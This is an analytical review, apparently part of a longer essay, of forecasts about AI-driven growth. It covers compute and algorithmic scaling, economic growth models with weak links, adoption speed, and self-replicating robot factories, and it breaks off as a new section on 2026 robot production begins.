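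MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the compute used in training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before it meets limits on electricity and other inputs. If it grows 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years from 2025. A new power station takes one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. Even with enough electricity, developers could run short of chips or training data, or delays in moving data between chips could limit the size of a run. Compute can keep growing after it reaches any of these limits, but probably not by 4.5-fold a year.

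### Algorithms that need scale

Better algorithms could sustain AI progress after compute growth slows. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a well-known estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of four or five times a year from the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models, but its 95 percent intervals run from as little as one (no gain) to ten. It assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because there was too little data to check.

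Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption. They trained small language models with and without important improvements, and measured the compute each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlapped. Adding estimates from other research brought the gains at small scale to less than a hundredfold, far short of 22,000.

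They then repeated the comparison at different scales. The largest change was from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the type behind current language models. The transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low standard of accuracy and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend, they estimated a 77-fold saving at 2017 levels of compute and, for an early transformer, a 352-fold saving at 2023 levels.

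Developers also changed how they divided additional compute between model size and training data. Until 2022, the standard advice was to put most of it into larger models. Researchers at DeepMind then showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this barely reduces the compute needed for small training runs but cuts it by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

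Together with the smaller improvements, these changes explain a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The two that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally. For a training run as small as 10¹⁶ operations, total progress over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from chips. Growth in compute may therefore explain much of the apparent progress in algorithms, because it let developers get more out of a few inventions.

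Such improvements also make the measured rate of progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same modern design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer, because the modern design is twice as efficient as the standard one at every size.

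This is serious evidence that algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing, but it relies on a lot of extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), a tiny fraction of what leading models have. Better tuning might have helped the LSTMs scale, which would shrink the difference. The study stops at 2023 and measures only the efficiency of initial training, so it misses later gains from teaching models to reason at length. Other researchers have estimated that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though reasoning models cost more to run.

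### What slower compute growth would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Improving A takes experiments, which use compute, E, and becomes harder as A rises:

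growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Compute therefore raises the time horizon directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through better algorithms. If all compute grows half as fast, both effects halve, and the time horizon also grows half as fast.

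Whitfill and colleagues combined this model with OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They projected that AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

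If compute stops growing, so that E is fixed, A keeps rising in the model, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, so AI improves ever more slowly. This result depends partly on leaving out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They don't let AI systems take over the research and speed it up, so the model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption.

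A test of one part of the theory used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. As the theory predicts, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

The forecast's dates already look outdated because it starts from a doubling time of seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Unless compute growth sped up just as much, this is also evidence against a fixed link between compute and the time horizon. The conclusion that slower compute growth means slower progress is more secure than any of the dates.

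### A halt after AI matches human researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very rapid technological progress would survive a halt in the growth of training runs. Their conservative scenario begins when AI systems collectively contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. From then on, training compute stays fixed and there is no software-only explosion. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the compute available to run AI doubles each year. Total AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (They also write "ten billion-fold", which doesn't match their own figures.)

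MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of technological progress in that time. They use estimates of the diminishing returns to research from Bloom and colleagues. An immediate 21.5-fold increase would make technology advance ten times as fast, and effort would then have to grow by 40 percent a year to keep up that pace as discoveries became harder. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for shortages of laboratories and equipment.

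Ten-million-fold is far above either figure. The calculation doesn't require superintelligence, since it counts only how many human-level researchers the AI systems are worth. But it is less convincing if extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a formula in which progress depends only on the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress a little more than tenfold, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. They accept that their conclusion is no longer clear in this case.

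Compute still grows in this scenario, because the compute for running AI rises a thousandfold. If that compute also stayed fixed, research effort would grow only through better algorithms. If algorithms improved 2.5 times a year, the gain over a decade would be about 9,500-fold, close to the cautious requirement and well above the 600-fold one. But they would have to keep improving at that rate with no growth in compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. If the rate fell below about 1.9 times a year, the gain would fall short of even the 600-fold requirement.

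The calculation also assumes that doubling training efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that doubling the number of researchers may take a fourfold gain in training efficiency. In that case, a 9,500-fold gain supports only about 100 times as many researchers. They defend the more generous assumption by pointing out that the price of running a model of a given quality fell about 500-fold in less than three years. But cheaper chips and price competition probably contributed to that fall.

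The effect of a halt in compute growth would depend heavily on when it happened. If compute stopped growing before AI could match human researchers, those researchers would have to close the gap with better algorithms, and their progress would probably keep slowing. If it stopped afterwards, with enough chips to run millions of AI researchers, a century of progress in a decade would still be possible, though much less likely than if compute kept growing.

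## Human-level AI that replaces labour across the economy

AI that matched human researchers could probably do many other jobs too, and researchers are only a small part of the workforce. Some economists argue that AI no better than people could make the economy grow about ten times as fast by doing ordinary work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against this. It counts growth as explosive in any year when world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

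### Workers that money can build

Today a growing economy can build more machines, but it can't build more people. Erdil and Besiroglu show why this matters with a standard production function:

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as buildings and machines. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23). Each further doubling requires twice as much new capital as the last and again raises output by only 23 percent, so growth fades unless technology improves. If workers and capital both double, output doubles too, and the larger output can pay for the next doubling. AI that could do a worker's job would make this possible, because people could then increase L by building more AI.

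How fast such an economy grows depends on what an AI worker costs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They assume that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would take about $15,000 worth of chips at the prices they use. The condition then holds if people invest at least 20 percent of output, as Western countries have often done. The calculation needs no improvement in technology and no fall in chip prices.

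The model's 30 percent growth rate depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power being about right, because growth is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Kurzweil estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth at the same saving rate is only 6 percent. With Nordhaus's estimate of 10¹⁸, growth is well below 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that capital wears out slowly. If all capital, including the AI workers, lost 10 percent of its value each year, growth would fall from 30 percent to 20 percent.

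### Increasing returns from ideas

A larger economy can also fund more research. Since AI workers are a kind of capital, Erdil and Besiroglu group them with other machines and write output as Y = A · K^β, where A is technology and K is capital. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. New ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that doubling research investment still raises A by about 25 percent in the long run (2^0.32 = 1.25). Doubling both capital and research investment therefore multiplies output by about 2.5.

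Growth is then hyperbolic, because each doubling of investment produces more than enough to fund the next. This happens whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Production can therefore depend to some extent on scarce inputs, such as land, that nobody can double. Without AI workers, capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the first production function, and the sum is only 0.62. AI workers would restore the feedback between population and ideas, which stopped when families began having fewer children as they grew richer.

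Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining driver is a burst of automation that causes a one-time rise in output. If AI automated enough work to raise output tenfold in eight years, growth would average 33 percent a year over that period, even if it then returned to normal.

They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, slow automation and a preference for human-made goods, but don't think these rule out explosive growth. They take regulation seriously, but think that preventing explosive growth this way would probably require lasting global coordination as AI became cheaper to train. They say critics who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They also warn that they are applying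 growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

Many different growth models predict explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu find significant, but the models agree largely because they all assume that AI can replace people in most or all work. The main dispute is whether AI will be able to do so, and how soon.

### Modelling the path to automation

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's simulation of how AI might come to replace workers. In the simulation, investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and algorithms, which together supply effective compute. The amount of effective compute used to train and run AI determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how much labour it supplies for each task. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more AI.

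Users of the simulation set its most important numbers, such as how much effective compute it would take to automate everything. The simulation therefore shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but is not evidence that they are right. It does include several constraints on growth: tasks complement one another, expanding chip production quickly costs extra, and users can add a resource, such as land, that never grows.

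*GATE* leaves out the supply of training data. It also treats an algorithmic improvement as equally useful at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is wrong. Some omissions, such as technological progress outside AI, make growth too slow, while others probably make it too fast. In the basic version, a planner who knows the future chooses all the investment, whereas real investors might hold back because they don't know whether automation will be profitable. In the model, people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again, and the truth is probably in between.

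### Ordinary jobs or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, bringing research's share to about 20 percent of the growth. Around half came from giving each worker more capital, and much of the rest from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

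Labour in general is a much larger target for automation than research and development. A 1 percent increase in labour is estimated to raise output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research and development. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

The 20 percent figure probably understates the importance of research, because companies buy more machines partly in response to new inventions. In a standard growth model with a labour elasticity of 0.6, an annual gain of 0.4 points from research adds about 0.67 points to productivity growth once investment has caught up. That is around 35 percent of the total.

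Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, thinks research could be the most important channel for AI's economic effects because it may change the growth rate itself. Research's share of past growth can't settle this, since nobody has increased research effort a thousandfold in a few years. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect the same AI to add more outside research.

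They also doubt that AI could take over research first. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. The others require handling samples, operating equipment or directing studies. AI able to do all this could do most other jobs too, so they expect widespread automation to come before full automation of research. This argument is good for laboratory science but weaker for AI research, where people do much of the work on computers and companies already use AI heavily for coding.

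### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones expects AI to change the economy greatly but slowly. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but expects their economic effect to be slowed by weak links, which are tasks that people can't skip or easily replace. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

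Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their model's key parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set it below 1, so the tasks that AI can't do limit output.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one-half. Suppose that a product needs design and assembly, and output is given by

1/Y = 1/design + 1/assembly.

If design and assembly are both 100, output is 50. If AI makes design free and unlimited, 1/design falls to zero and output rises to 100. Design made up half the cost, so making it free doubles output. In general, making a task free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the task's share of output. For other values of σ, the formula becomes

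gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives the factor by which output rises when AI makes some of the economy's tasks free.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (one-third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(Jones and Tonetti give 1.18 for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 1.19.)

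At σ = 0.3, their main assumption, even free and unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ. In January they used 0.5 for this example and got a gain of 50 percent, according to a passage quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that a later draft used 0.2, which would reduce the gain to 11 percent.

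The formula also holds the output of every other task fixed. If AI did all the office work, some office workers would move into nursing or construction, and output in those fields would rise. The gains in the table are therefore too low for an economy that has had time to adjust.

Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. The January draft reports that a chip held about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of income paid to the owners of computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper. But this record, like Nordhaus's tests, is a poor guide to AI that can do whole jobs.

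### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on past automation. In their model, a company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't immediately raise productivity. Productivity rises later because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. They estimate that in US private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed.

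They estimate that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They calculate that if companies had kept improving machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, would have been lost.

This history relies on estimates from ChatGPT, a weakness Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in their January draft. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each one was automated at different dates. By its estimates, private business automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Such an error would invalidate the forecasts but not the general argument about weak links.

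### Two forecasts from the same model

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

In the baseline, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. The estimated gain in income by 2060 from this faster growth was 19 percent in the January 2026 version, 13 percent in the March version, and about 15 percent in Jones's May slides, the latest version with full charts.

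In the fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Growth in 2040 is almost 10 percent a year in the March draft and 13 percent in the May slides, a rate that doubles output in less than six years. Growth continues to accelerate, and in the March version income becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do.

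Weak links therefore delay the explosion in this scenario but do not prevent it. Going from ordinary growth to an explosion within about 40 years would still be a sharp transition. Jones and Tonetti regard both scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

The two scenarios differ in the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output.

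For private business, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or slightly below 1, and the full calculation gives 0.95. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4 percent, Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the steady rate is 19 percent a year. World output would then double about every four years, but the baseline economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate.

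By this approximation, Φ would reach 1 if companies automated 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent. That difference is much smaller than the likely error in ChatGPT's estimates, so the model can't reliably predict whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti's conclusions about the next few decades are more reliable, because incomes in the baseline barely differ for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep some forever.

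### How soon people stop being the weak link

Jones and Tonetti agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that if machines did every task, output would depend only on capital and growth would explode. But if 5 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They suggest that the tasks people will probably do for at least several decades include looking after a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring an old building and teaching kindergarten.

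Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any such task that growth requires, and that annual growth will be at least 30 percent by 2040. The post argues that σ matters much less once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's forecasts end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

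Robotics is the weakest part of this forecast. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can now learn about as well as people and mainly needs more data and compute, so the remaining problems are fairly ordinary engineering ones. But the main evidence for rapid automation is METR's time horizon and similar benchmarks of cognitive work. Bayesian Investor assumes the trend will extend to physical tasks, which those benchmarks don't measure.

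Bayesian Investor makes a better point: measured growth may slow because people spend much of their income on live sport or human nurses, but neither is needed to build power stations. An economy could multiply its factories while a growing share of spending went to work that only people can do, or that customers want people to do. The official growth rate would then understate how much the world had changed.

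Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the January version contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to focus research on whatever was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and no way for AI to improve itself. Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model. *GATE* has digital workers and AI research, but it relies on a simple rule for how compute leads to automation.

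Davidson and colleagues (2026) built a model in which research in different fields is connected. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in the model can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The pace of automation therefore matters more than whether bottlenecks exist.

### The pace of adoption

Even if AI could do a job, employers might take years to start using it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will depend on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. They expect these changes to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them.

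Jones gives similar historical examples in his slides. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so AI that helped with it made the rest of their work more valuable.

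Recent American data show no clear acceleration in productivity growth, even though more people and companies are using generative AI. Slow adoption could explain this, but so could weak links or AI that isn't yet good enough to do whole jobs. The data are little help in predicting what would happen if AI could do whole jobs.

The comparison with electricity is also less convincing for AI that fully matches a human worker. A company that hires another remote accountant doesn't have to redesign its offices. If an AI accountant could join the same meetings and use the same software, the company would have much less to reorganise, and new companies could start with mostly AI staff. Licensing rules, legal liability and customers' distrust would still slow adoption in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for the years before AI can do whole jobs, and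 for work where mistakes are dangerous.

### Compute for the AI workers

None of these calculations requires superintelligence. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, each AI worker does as much as one person, and output grows because the number of AI workers grows. More intelligent AI might speed up growth by finding ways around weak links, but the loop works without it.

Replacing labour across the economy would be much harder without more compute. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to learn new tasks mainly because companies keep building computing infrastructure, and in *GATE*, automation also depends on effective compute. Once AI could replace people, each additional AI worker would need chips to run on. At Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 each, matching the US labour force of 165 million with AI workers would cost about $2.5 trillion, or half of annual US capital investment.

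If output and the AI workforce both grew by 30 percent a year, with no improvement in chips or algorithms, the stock of chips would have to grow at the same rate. That is much slower than the recent 2.3-fold annual growth in installed Nvidia computing power, though the 30 percent growth would have to continue from a much larger base. Compute would still grow exponentially, but only because a growing economy kept buying more chips, which would not have to get any cheaper. By contrast, in an earlier model by Hanson, output grows by around 40 percent a year once machines have taken over most jobs, because computing capacity improves at about that rate.

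If the stock of chips stopped growing, the number of AI workers could increase only through better algorithms. Without those, the economy would be adding capital to a fixed workforce, and growth would fade. But output could settle at a much higher level if the chip stock stopped growing late. With enough chips for nine AI workers to every human one, the workforce would be ten times its original size. Output would rise about fivefold (10^0.7) before any new investment in other capital, and tenfold once that capital had caught up. If the tenfold rise took fifteen years, growth would average nearly 17 percent a year.

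## Robot factories that build more robot factories

An economy of AI workers would still need chips, power stations and machine tools, and today people do much of the work to make them. If robots took over that work, factories could build the machines for more factories, and physical output could grow without more people. The idea is much older than today's AI, and its early versions didn't require machines smarter than their designers.

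### From automata to a lunar factory

In lectures in the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. He described a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs both. The machine also carries a description of these three parts. The constructor follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and the copier adds a duplicate of the description so that the new machine can copy itself too. Arthur Burks edited the work after von Neumann's death and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

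Von Neumann's machine took finished parts from its surroundings, whereas a real factory would have to start from ore. Nobody has built such a factory, but in the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed one for the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, run on sunlight, mine the lunar soil and build the equivalent of itself in about a year. The group estimated in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* that the factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own mass. Earth would send the rest, mostly light, hard-to-make parts such as microchips and ball bearings. After ten doublings the factory would weigh about 100,000 tons, and even if Earth supplied only 4 percent of that, it would have shipped about 4,000 tons of parts.

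### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar applied the idea to advanced AI in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect many factories to make parts for one another's machines, rather than a single robot to copy itself. Together, the factories could reproduce the whole system.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human labourers. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that AI could watch them and give advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make individual workers twice as productive and better-run companies three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold gain, which they round to ten.

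Tenfold is probably too high. If the number of workers doubles but the number of machines doesn't, output rises by only about 60 percent under the production function that Erdil and Besiroglu use. The gain from better-run companies also looks too high. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses American data in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could remove only about a third of the differences between plants.

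The second stage begins when robots can fully replace human manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which the machines shrink to the atomic scale.

### Estimating the first doubling

Their main estimate asks how long today's factories take to produce their own value in new goods. Davidson and Hadshar put the value added by American manufacturing in 2022 at "$2.6bn" and its physical capital at "$5.4bn", but they must mean trillions. NAM's *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) reports value added of $2.9 trillion at an annual rate late that year, and the standards agency NIST gives $2.3 trillion for the year in 2012 prices. As for capital, CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* shows that hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022. The slip doesn't affect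 the ratio. They also wrote their formula upside down, and the right way up it is

doubling time ≈ capital / value added per year = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This leaves out compounding. If factories reinvest their output as they produce it, the same figures imply a doubling time of 1.4 years, or 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital wears out each year.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year figure. They lengthen it because factories take time to build and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. They shorten it because automated factories could run day and night, which they think more than makes up for the labour. They reach one year or less mainly by supposing that "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs" would run the factories two to four times as productively. Without superintelligence, this method therefore supports a figure nearer two years.

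Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years, because the robots' work would also have to cover the cost of new factories, and then shorten it again to allow for cheap AI labour in making robots. They trust this method less, with good reason. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common.

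### What the whole economy would have to build

Factories also depend on mines, power stations and builders, which the manufacturing figures leave out. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The paper assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, but that there is no superintelligence or other new technology.

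The calculation finds the fastest rate, g, at which every industry can expand together if the economy reinvests everything:

output = materials used up + worn-out capital replaced + g × capital stock.

Suppose there is only one industry, and it needs 90 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that dollar uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement machinery. The remaining 45 cents can be added to the 90 cents of capital, so capital can grow by 50 percent a year. The real calculation covers about 400 industries at once. Binder calls the result the "Von Neumann growth rate", after a model of an expanding economy that von Neumann developed separately from his work on self-reproducing machines.

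The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one complication at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in years.

| Assumption added | Factories run today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing have realistic costs | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
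| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's headline figure of roughly one year applies to an economy that reinvests everything. Even in the slowest case in the table, the economy grows about 26 percent a year, many times the present rate. Similar calculations for other rich countries give comparable results.

Today's economy couldn't grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. In the second part of the series, Binder models how this mix would change, using energy production as a measure of the economy's size. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. This would be slow by Christiano's test, but growth would still exceed 30 percent a year within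 about seven years of full automation.

Manufacturers have spent decades buying machines to save labour, which makes sense only while labour is expensive. If robot labour were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate implied by American production methods has more than halved since 1947. He gets doubling times of four to eight months by choosing among old and new methods and dropping things that only people need, such as offices. These figures are much less certain because they depend on comparing goods and prices across seventy years.

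### How growth could accelerate

With fixed technology, robots that build more robots multiply exponentially. Growth becomes hyperbolic if robots also get cheaper to build as their numbers rise, because halving the cost lets the same resources build twice as many. In many industries, costs have fallen by a fairly steady percentage each time production doubled, a pattern called an experience curve.

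Davidson and Hadshar expect costs to halve after one to five doublings, and three is the figure for the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The total time is then

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for a thousandfold increase | Limit of the total time |
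|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | No limit |

The acceleration could be slower than this. Todd (2025) notes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the cost of solar energy fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production, so it halved about every three doublings. But estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. At 5 percent, costs take more than 13 doublings to halve, and the total time becomes 27 years.

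Experience curves also come from industries where output usually took years to double. If some of the savings came from research done elsewhere in the meantime, robot makers that doubled output every few months would cut costs less with each doubling. Mines, buildings and power stations must also get cheaper, as well as robots. Davidson and Hadshar accept that whichever of these improved most slowly could hold back the rest.

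They still extend the curves a long way. One-twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots that used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number people had made by 2025, or thirty more doublings. If costs halve every five doublings, growth is 64 times as fast after thirty, and the doubling time falls from a year to under six days. For comparison, a rat population can double in six weeks and a fruit fly population in days.

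### Limits on the loop

Construction time would slow this acceleration long before robots filled the Earth. Binder illustrates the problem with a simple economy in which new capital becomes useful only after a delay, τ (tau). If capital would grow at rate a without the delay, its actual growth rate, g, satisfies

g = a · e^(−gτ).

With a six-month delay and *a* = 1 per year, capital doubles in 12 months, instead of 8 without the delay. If factories become 100 times as productive, it doubles in about six weeks instead of two and a half days. Further productivity gains therefore add less and less to growth unless people or robots also learn to build factories faster. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

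Solar power imposes a similar delay. With current technology, a solar panel takes about a year to collect the energy needed to make another panel. If every panel's energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could double in about eight months. An economy that also needs energy for steel and robots must grow more slowly. In Binder's model, switching from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. The longer figure assumes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this is too little. Future technology might shorten the delay greatly, since some small living plants, which also run on sunlight, double their mass in a few days.

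Minerals matter less at first. Mining is about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely affect growth. Oil is the exception, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent today, and Binder expects about 0.15 percent in an economy ten times as large. Below roughly 0.1 percent, extraction may take at least 100 times as much energy, though aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. This is good evidence that minerals wouldn't prevent a tenfold expansion, but weak evidence about a billionfold one.

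Human demand might also run out. Another commenter asked who would keep buying cars if the economy doubled every month. Binder calculates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Growth beyond that would probably depend on other motives, such as an arms race.

Binder expects regulation to delay the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that banned them. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. This argument is less convincing while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, because governments could restrict the supply.

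### Robots in 2026

Existing robots are far from being able to run such an economy. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025.

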